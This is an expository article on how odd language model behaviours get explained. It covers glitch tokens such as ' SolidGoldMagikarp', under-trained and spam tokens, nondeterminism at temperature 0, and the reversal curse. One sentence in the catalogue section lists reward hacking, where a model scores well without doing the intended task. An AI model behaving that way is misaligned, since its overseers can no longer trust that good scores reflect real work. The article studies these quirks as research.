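# Language model quirks that became explained phenomena

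## How an odd output becomes an explained phenomenon

A quirk of a language model is a surprising, repeatable behavior that nobody designed and that at first has no explanation. For example, when Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute" over many attempts. Researchers have since worked out the causes of some of these quirks, and in some cases they can switch the behavior on and off. People discussed other quirks for a while and then moved on without explaining them. Understanding both kinds of case requires some knowledge of how a language model works and a standard for when an explanation is good enough.

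### How a language model works

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. To write an answer, software picks a continuation according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all current models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors in a sample of text, so that common strings become single tokens. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) gives the usual vocabulary size as 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. In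 its example, a tokenizer might split "preposterous" into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model receives the index numbers of these tokens, not their letters.

Each index number selects an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token inside the model. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward network processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector already at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Because later layers work from this sum, researchers can read the model's intermediate values (its activations) there, or add their own vector and see how the output changes.

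Attention works by weighted averaging. From the vector at each position $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value. It compares the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the results into weights with a function called softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position then receives the average of the values under these weights. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a position can't give every token zero weight, even when none is relevant, and any weight one token loses has to go to others. The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Every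 position can therefore draw on the first token, which can draw only on itself. Developers also supply information about position, because comparing queries and keys would otherwise ignore most of the word order. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Training sets the model's parameters, including its embeddings. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and at each position an algorithm computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in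 which the model generates responses, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. When the reward applies to a whole response, training can also strengthen a stylistic habit that merely happened to accompany good answers. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

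### Five stages of explanation

The field has no accepted scale for how far along an explanation is. The stages in this table are only meant for comparing the cases that follow.

| Stage | What researchers have | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | A description of the behavior and of the input that brings it out | Someone else can reproduce it |
| Measured under control | Rates over many inputs, with a comparison condition | The effect survives rewording and repeated sampling |
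| Cause located | A specific feature of the data, the architecture or the training | Changing that feature alone changes the behavior |
| Theory that predicts new results | An account of why the cause has this effect | The account forecasts something nobody had observed, and the forecast could have failed |
| Intervention | A way to remove or produce the effect | The effect goes or comes on demand, and other behavior stays roughly intact |

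Most disputes are about whether anyone has located the cause. A proposed cause usually begins as a correlation, and correlations are easy to find. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) demonstrated this with a parody in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They used two well-known puzzles about neural networks. In double descent, error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. In grokking, a network masters its training examples early but handles new ones well only much later. They counted how many of each network's parameters were prime numbers after rounding, and the count tracked performance in both cases. Anyone could invent an explanation for that correlation (they supply one, about hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data), and a method based on it would be useless.

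To test a suspected cause of an odd output, researchers need to change it while keeping everything else the same. This can mean retraining the model without a particular batch of training examples, or disabling a component inside the network or overwriting its output. The evidence is stronger if the effect grows and shrinks with the size of the change, and if making the same kind of change to other possible causes has no effect.

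Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, followed the early stages roughly in order, so their work is a useful model. One of their puzzles was that assistants contradict users who are right. When a user asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. To find more such faults, they built a search tool, SURF, which describes prompts by attributes such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, one model typically writes 360 prompts from combinations of up to five attributes, and another model grades the replies from 0 to 100 for the fault. The next round draws more heavily on the attributes behind the highest scores. As a control, the team reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to every rewording. The faults generally recurred in tens of percent of the replies,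 except in a search for misplaced mathematics, which found little. These rates are for prompts that a search had selected, so they don't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem.

To find the cause, the team needed a model with public training data, so it chose Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. A second tool, TURF, starts from a faulty reply and searches for the prompt feature that triggered it and the pattern in the fine-tuning data that taught the model this association. Developers assemble post-training data in chunks, each with its own purpose, and the team believes that the model also learns a chunk's accidental regularities. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, for instance, the model may learn to answer formal language with code. A match between a fault and a pattern in the data is only a correlation, so the team also used data ablations, experiments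 that change the suspected training data, to establish causality. SURF found similar faults in Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, but outsiders cannot run these experiments on them because the companies do not release the training data.

After researchers find the cause of an odd output, they still need a theory to explain why it has that effect and predict what else it should do. Prediction alone is not enough, because a good summary of past behavior also predicts. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which can describe and predict very well, and explanatory models. A curve that fits a language model's error rate on long inputs is a phenomenal model. It becomes part of an explanation when someone derives its shape from how the language model works or how it learned.

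Locating a cause and intervening on it are similar, since both involve changing something. But researchers can locate a cause in a small model they trained for the purpose, while the intervention stage requires controlling the effect in the kind of model where people first observed it. Producing an effect on purpose is usually stronger evidence for an explanation than removing it, because almost any damage to a network will remove some behavior. Filtering out an embarrassing output does not remove its cause.

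Cases can go through these stages out of order or repeat them. A developer may fix a quirk before anyone understands it, and a cause that holds in one model may need to be measured again in the next. Researchers predicted from theory that answer probability would affect accuracy, and only later observed the effect.

### Where the quirks come from

Researchers can find odd outputs to study in several catalogs. Josh Engels, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind, collected about 50 odd results from the literature. Engels did this partly because sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's activations into readable parts, had done less well on practical tasks than Engels had hoped. Researchers could use a list of real puzzles to test any method, including careful black-box experiments. The list runs from famous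 results such as reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task, to obscure ones such as "fork tokens", single tokens at which the rest of an answer can go in different directions.

Chang and Bergen's much broader survey covers over 250 studies of how English-language models behave before any task-specific fine-tuning. The studies examine grammar, meaning, world knowledge, reasoning, memorized text and social bias. Chang and Bergen loosely attribute many weaknesses to over-generalizing or under-generalizing patterns in text. A model may apply a pattern where it does not belong, or fail to apply it to a new case. These categories help sort the findings but explain few of them, since one can apply either label to an error after the fact. The survey includes work only up to 2023 and excludes most of post-training, where several of the stranger recent quirks originate.

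Forum posts are faster than papers but less reliable. Rumbelow and Watkins published on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, where readers can start testing a claim the same day. Such claims are often hard to verify later, because a hosted chatbot can change overnight and a screenshot may be the only record of the version that misbehaved.

Developers, by contrast, have full access to their models but little outside checking. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes simple AI agents that write their own prompts to look for differences in behavior between two models. An agent can follow up on a hint and check it, so it may find rare differences that a fixed set of prompts can miss. In later updates from the same team, Engels and colleagues attributed many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's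 Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example responses.

### Whether description should come first

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, separates behavioral study, which looks only at inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that behavioral study should come first, and that researchers should ask what models do, then how, and finally why. On this view, collecting odd outputs is useful scientific work even before anyone can explain them.

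One argument for keeping an inventory of model behaviors starts with an imaginary model, the Newformer. It beats every Transformer, has no attention mechanism, and costs so much that nobody can train it again. Most tools for looking inside Transformers would be useless on it, but a good inventory of behaviors would still apply. Researchers could immediately check whether the Newformer repeats itself too much or copies from its input. Something similar happened when the field moved from recurrent networks to Transformers without ever having explained how the older models worked.

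Researchers first noticed that Transformers copy strings from their input. That observation led others to the attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that do the copying, and then to induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns and appear to underlie the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Research without an observed behavior to guide it can go wrong. Several groups found that language model embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions, took this for a defect and tried to repair it. Later studies suggested that the crowding may do no harm and may even help.

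Holtzman and colleagues also define what makes a description useful. A behavior $B$ is a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input, such as whether the model $M$ will get stuck in a loop. Its value is the information it gives about the output, $I(M;B) = H(M) - H(M \mid B)$, where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The best behaviors are short to state and remove a lot of uncertainty. Shortness matters because, for a model without randomness, the most informative "behavior" is a copy of the model itself, which explains nothing.

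Jeffares and van der Schaar make almost the same remark about a complete list of a network's computations, but they also raise the most serious objection to behavior-first research. Writing about deep learning phenomena in general, they argue that a field that starts from surprising behaviors tends to treat each as an isolated puzzle and produce "narrow ad hoc hypotheses", when it should use the puzzles to test and repair broad theories. Many famous puzzles hardly occur in practice. They quote Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the much-studied "lottery ticket" hypothesis about small trainable subnetworks, as saying that people should no longer work on it as a research area. Holtzman and colleagues anticipate the danger of a new explanation for every oddity and hope to avoid it by preferring short rules. But a short rule can compress a model's outputs well and still have nothing to do with their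 cause, as the prime numbers show.

Jeffares and van der Schaar direct their objection at edge cases without practical importance, and they accept that a problem in real use may deserve its own study. Several language model quirks turned up in products that people use every day. They also recommend thorough cataloging as a first step, so the disagreement over order is smaller than it looks. Their objection still applies to the later stages, where they want an explanation to prove useful on data other than the data that suggested it.

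*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that two systems can produce similar outputs through different internal computations, so even a perfect description of a model's behavior leaves the mechanism open. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) argues that changing a prompt is also an intervention, and that prompting and studying a model's internals complement each other. It also treats a model's sensitivity to tiny changes of wording, a common complaint about prompting, as evidence about what drives the model. Its best example is a study of shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and did far worse with other shifts. This pattern strongly suggests that the training text is responsible, and finding it didn't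 require examining the model's internals. Confirming the explanation would require training a model on text with a different mix of shifts.

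## Glitch tokens and the tokenizer mismatch behind them

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a language model behave erratically, usually because it rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. As with the shift ciphers, the explanation lies in the training text, but here the tokenizer and the model each have their own, and most glitch tokens result from differences between the two.

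### An accidental discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they came across the strings while developing a method for finding the prompt most likely to produce a chosen output. The method depended on tokens with related meanings having nearby embeddings. To check this, they clustered the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two open models that share GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They then looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster, expecting a typical member. The same few strings kept appearing regardless of the cluster's topic, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (some tokens include a leading space).

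Many glitch tokens turned out to have embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257. The initial guess, that they had the shortest embeddings, was wrong. A reader of the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, recognized a known effect called hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points can be the nearest neighbors of many others, and points near the average are the most likely to be these hubs.

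Web searches revealed little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them, but it could not repeat them and returned " TheNitromeFan" as "182". Because ChatGPT was changing from day to day and had no adjustable settings, they switched to davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, and tried 12 ways of asking it to repeat a string. Its replies included claims that it could not hear, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and insults. For " petertodd" and " Leilan", the replies kept returning to strange themes.

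They then screened the whole vocabulary by asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Simple text matching ruled out all but a few thousand, and giving these to ChatGPT in lists of 50 narrowed them to 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". ChatGPT completed "bsite" to "website", for example, which is a typical confused case. The line between the groups was a matter of judgment, and it became important later, when other researchers counted glitch tokens by stricter tests.

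In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three open models a few examples of correct copying and then a string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 suspect tokens. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the 85, and the largest, GPT2-xl, copied 43. Since GPT-J copied every nonsense string, the strangeness of the text can't explain its failures on the suspect tokens. The nonsense strings had no tokens of their own, so GPT-J received each one as several familiar tokens.

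Their first explanation, which they called partial, was that OpenAI had built the tokenizer from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully chosen text, so some tokens would have played almost no part in training. They admitted they had no good argument for why such tokens should lie near the average embedding. OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, well before anyone had tested the explanation.

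### How a vocabulary fills with unused tokens

Each merge in byte pair encoding adds one token to the vocabulary and gives it the next free number. Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size. To process new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The procedure doesn't check whether a string is useful or will ever appear in the model's input.

Some glitch tokens come from usernames on Reddit's r/counting forum, where members count upwards together, one number per post. One member, davidjl123, posted there 163,477 times, according to Willison (2023), and " davidjl" became a token. So did the names of other prolific counters, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan, whom *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the third post in the series, found in the forum's "Hall of Counters". The tokens are numbered in the order they were built, with " TheNitrome" at 42,089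 and " TheNitromeFan" at 42,090. If the model's training text left out most of these pages, the names stayed in the vocabulary but the model had almost no examples of them to learn from. OpenAI has not published that text, so for GPT-3 the omission remains an inference.

The third post traced other tokens to game logs, to the code behind an online shop, and to a Japanese mobile game's promotion with an ice cream chain. It found no source for "?????-?????-" and predicted that " practition" would probably remain unexplained.

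The token " practition" is left over from the merging process. The tokenizer created it as number 17,629, then used it to build " practitioners" (24,068) and " practitioner" (32,110). From then on, the tokenizer used the longer tokens whenever those words appeared, but the fragment stayed because byte pair encoding never deletes an entry. It now occurs only by accident. OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, contains 13 instances, mostly from misspellings and words broken across lines. For example, the misspelling " practitionerr" becomes " practition" plus "err", because "err" is an older token and its merge comes first. This kind of glitch token can arise even when the tokenizer and the model use the same text.

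Tokenizers build tokens by merging whole pieces, so some fragments of a word never become tokens. A commenter on *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* was puzzled that " behavi" and " behavior" are both tokens while " behavio" is not. Merging can join " behavi" and "or" directly into " behavior" without creating " behavio".

### What training does to an unused token

A token $v$ has two vectors, which some models keep separate and others merge into one. The first is the input embedding $e_v$, which represents the token when it appears in the text. If $v$ is absent from a training step, the gradient for $e_v$ is zero. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the embedding of a token that never appears is, after $n$ steps,

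$$e_v^{(n)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n \, e_v^{(0)}$$

so it fades toward zero. Without weight decay it keeps its random starting value.

The second is the output vector $w_v$. The model scores $v$ as the next token by taking the dot product of $w_v$ with $h$, the final vector at the current position. The gradient of the loss for this vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\, h$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, $y_v$ is always 0, so every step subtracts a small multiple of $h$ from $w_v$. All unused tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average $h$, and their scores become very low.

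These two effects account for the failed repetitions. When a user asks the model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the layers receive a vector they were never trained to use, and the only correct token scores near the bottom of the vocabulary. The effects do not account for what the model outputs instead, and nobody has explained why that word is "distribute".

### Testing the explanation on open models

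In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this account into a detection method and tested it on a wide range of open models. They call the tokens "under-trained" and use "untrained" only when they have clear evidence that a token never occurred in training.

For models with separate input and output vectors, their indicator is simply the length of the input embedding, $\lVert e_v \rVert$. Short embeddings are suspicious. For models that use one matrix for both purposes ("tied" embeddings), this does not work, because the output updates reach every token at every step. Land and Bartolo instead started from a set $R$ of tokens that were almost certainly unused, such as entries that developers had reserved for later. They averaged the output vectors of these tokens,

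$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} w_r$$

and measured how far the direction of every other token's vector was from this average:

$$C_v = 1 - \frac{w_v \cdot \bar{w}}{\lVert w_v \rVert \, \lVert \bar{w} \rVert}$$

A small $C_v$ means that a token has drifted in the same direction as the unused ones. "Fishing for Magikarp" then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, using repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. A token was confirmed as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

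The best evidence comes from OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers could supply counts of how often each token had appeared in the first pass through the training data. The indicators tracked these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. Testing only the 993 most suspect tokens had found 175 of these, or about 92%, with a fiftieth as many tests. In OLMo, at least, researchers could therefore examine each step from a token's rarity in the data to its odd vector to the model's failure to produce it.

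Developers often borrow a tokenizer from another project, which created a natural experiment:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 / 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both come from the research group EleutherAI, which trained them on a public dataset called the Pile. GPT-J uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has 200 confirmed glitch tokens, while GPT-NeoX uses a tokenizer that EleutherAI built from the Pile and has 10. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has 178 (Land and Bartolo give slightly different totals for OLMo in their text and their table). The first comparison changes the tokenizer and the second changes the training text. Both fit the mismatch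 account, in which whether a string is a glitch token depends on the tokenizer and the training text together. The models also differ in size and training details, so this evidence is weaker than a designed experiment. " SolidGoldMagikarp" itself is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text used to train its tokenizer, which let Land and Bartolo trace some tokens to single files. One file repeated a long passage of dummy Latin to demonstrate variable names in Java. Another held word lists for a puzzle game, sorted by dialect, and added several Swiss German tokens to the vocabulary. Byte pair encoding counts total occurrences, so one repetitive file can outweigh thousands of normal ones. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to a merge. They also recommend building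 the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, before the full training run.

The account also predicted failures in models whose weights are private. Many tokens that had failed in open models using the GPT-4 tokenizer also failed in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mistral's "medium" model, which a leak had linked to Llama 2, could not repeat strings that were typically under-trained in Llama 2. Some fragments picked from the Claude 2 tokenizer caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes matching several of OpenAI's instruction-following models to their base models by comparing their responses to glitch tokens. This suggests that the responses come from pretraining and survive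 fine-tuning.

Researchers have only partly explained why the embeddings of glitch tokens sit in different places in different models. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found them near the average embedding in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but mostly as far from it as possible in GPT2-xl. They suggested that the embeddings might have stayed close to their starting values, which could differ between models. Land and Bartolo's results show that where an unused embedding ends up depends on its starting value, on weight decay, and on whether the input and output embeddings are tied. OLMo v1, for example, applied no weight decay to its embeddings, so an embedding's length didn't indicate whether its token was unused. But both GPT-2 models use tied embeddings, and the theory doesn't explain why they differ so sharply.

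### Spam in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and its successors

The tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 brought new glitch tokens. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label its Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling, such as "everyday lottery", and 219 related to pornography. OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 use the same vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found only 48 polluted tokens (1%) in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models, 17 in DeepSeek's and none in GPT-4's.

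GPT-4o repeated 96.0% of normal long Chinese tokens correctly but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. When asked to explain the tokens, it was correct on 88.0% of the normal ones and 43.7% of the polluted ones. The older GPT-4-turbo, whose tokenizer splits the polluted strings into shorter tokens, repeated all of them correctly, so the text itself was not too difficult for a GPT model of that generation.

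Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was in the pretraining data and that later stages of training dropped it, whereas in the 2023 case the strings were missing from the model's training text. They cite a Chinese news page from a public web collection that has ordinary articles in the middle and gambling phrases at the top and bottom, one of them repeated 67 times. They also estimate that pages related to one pornographic actor make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. Neither the page nor the estimate proves much about OpenAI's data, and they acknowledge that they can't check the estimate against the real data.

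Better evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights and the same tokenizer as GPT-5. In their embedding matrix, about 936 tokens have very short vectors. Nearly all of these are reserved entries or bytes that valid text doesn't use, as Land and Bartolo's account predicts. But the Chinese spam tokens have some of the longest vectors of any tokens outside the basic Latin character set. A search for short embeddings would miss them, and so would a search near the average embedding, where the 2023 strings lay in GPT-J.

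The long vectors suggest that these tokens did receive updates in training, and the models' answers support this. GPT-5 recognizes one token, a phrase advertising free explicit videos, as Chinese and related to watching something, which would be unlikely if the token had never occurred in training. In a test of the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors, OpenAI's models recognized some and failed on many others, while Claude 4, the control, answered correctly every time. Some errors preserve part of the meaning. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people". An under-trained token may thus carry a rough meaning without the link to its exact spelling. It is still unclear why the vectors are so long, because many influences affect vector length and only training runs that vary them one at a time could separate them.

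The output weights may be a better place to look for glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) split the output matrix of the larger gpt-oss model into its main directions and scored every token by its position along them. Without running the model, this method picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch. That is only one known case, and Land and Bartolo tested their method far more thoroughly.

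### From a fraction of a percent to more than a tenth

Land and Bartolo found that typically 0.1–1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. Recent work reports figures above 10%, mostly because the definition has changed. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of three tasks: repeating it, spelling it out or counting its characters. They identified 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens of three tokenizers. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the same three tasks to every token in ten models.

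| Work | What makes a token a glitch | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every prompt that invites it | Usually 0.1–1% |
| Li and colleagues | Failure to repeat, spell or count it | About 4% |
| Tang and colleagues, repetition only | Failure to repeat it exactly | About 7–10% |
| Tang and colleagues, full test | Failure to repeat, spell or count it | 11.9–19.5% |

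Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 such tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The two models are too similar for training to have failed on forty times as many tokens in one as in the other. The counts differ because Tang and colleagues used a broader definition. Under it, "bsite" would be a glitch token if the model answered "website" when asked to repeat it, whereas Rumbelow and Watkins had set such cases aside as merely confused.

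Models also struggle with spelling and counting for a reason unrelated to rare tokens, which is that they receive token numbers rather than letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures seem to belong to particular tokens. That is a fair point, but some of those tokens may fail because they are longer or odder than others. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has the same vocabulary as the 8-billion-parameter one but fails on 15,878 tokens, about 6,000 fewer, so the count evidently depends on the model's ability as well as its vocabulary. The figures above 10% are best read as the share of tokens that a given model handles unreliably, of which only a small part are under-trained.

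### Repairing the tokens from outside

Even the milder cases can give users wrong answers. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, describes a game about building forts. It answers correctly when the name is written with a space in the middle. They also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though the evidence for the last two is a bug report and a forum post.

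Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token makes the tokenizer stop at the shorter pieces, but it can also break normal tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens went up. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer has to form it before it can form "Infrastructure".

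GlitchPatch is a method that leaves the tokenizer unchanged and edits its output. It replaces each known glitch token in the finished sequence with several normal tokens that spell the same bytes, so neither the text nor the model's weights change. Choosing the replacement is the difficult part, because most strings can be split in many ways and no rule works for all of them. For each glitch token, the method ranks the possible splits by how reliably the model handles the pieces and their neighbors. It then tries the top eight in full prompts and accepts the best one only if it also passes a separate set of prompts not used to choose it.

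Across the ten models, this repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens and lowered their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. Normal tokens can't get worse, because the software never touches them. Earlier methods, which work inside the model, repaired fewer in the same comparison: correcting activations repaired 24.6%, editing embeddings 58.4%, and adding a small trained component 70.7%. On practical tasks such as copying text and completing names in code, accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens couldn't be repaired this way because they had no alternative spelling in normal tokens. Developers also have to rebuild the replacement table whenever they retrain the model.

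GlitchPatch is also evidence about the cause. The same model answers correctly when the same text is split into different tokens, so in those cases the fault must lie with the original token. The 85% figure makes this look simpler than it is, because it depends on searching for the split that works best. A plainer test replaces each glitch token with the two pieces it was merged from, without any search, and this repaired 38–44% in the three models where it was tried. For the rest, either the pieces were poor too, or the problem had another cause and changing the tokens only happens to ease it.

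### Why the answers varied at temperature 0

Rumbelow and Watkins also found that prompts containing glitch tokens often produced different answers when repeated at temperature 0, which had no obvious connection to the vocabulary. Temperature controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of the next token. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But when Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " guiActiveUn" at this setting, it replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

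Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Such tiny errors normally don't matter, because the most likely token is well ahead of the second. Rumbelow and Watkins supposed that a glitch token leaves several candidates almost equally likely, so a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can be very different.

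But rounding alone doesn't explain variation, since a computer that repeats the same additions in the same order makes the same errors. A server handles requests from many users in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The usual explanation had been that a graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab rejected this as the main cause. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the company points out that running a language model usually involves no additions whose order depends on which processor core finishes first.

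The company tested this by rewriting the relevant routines so that the order of addition stays the same for every batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with the old routines, while all 1,000 outputs matched with the new ones. The new routines are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown at 61.5% in the original version and at 34.35% on average after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the routines.

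Nobody seems to have retested the 2023 cases. OpenAI never released the weights of davinci-instruct-beta and has since withdrawn the model, so researchers can no longer rerun the original prompts on it. Changing batches probably cause the small differences, but they affect every prompt, and the idea that glitch tokens leave the top candidates for the next token unusually close is still a guess. Researchers could easily check it on GPT-J by varying the batch size themselves and comparing the gap between the top two candidates after glitch tokens and after ordinary words.

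## The reversal curse and why facts are learned in one direction

The reversal curse affects facts that a model saw in only one order during training, unlike glitch tokens, which come from text it rarely or never saw. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer questions that need "B is A", even when the second follows from the first.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 invent people with matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. They also included another 30 facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

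The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, learned the description-first facts well. Given a description, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. For the name-first facts the figures were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.)

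A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the fact. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the same dataset. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs, on models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest model failed as completely as the smallest. Training the smallest model on 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did switching to Meta's Llama.

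However, when the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly, and even the smallest scored at least 96%. The models could therefore make the inference. They failed only when they had to recall the fact from their parameters after being given the part that came second in the training text.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect using facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

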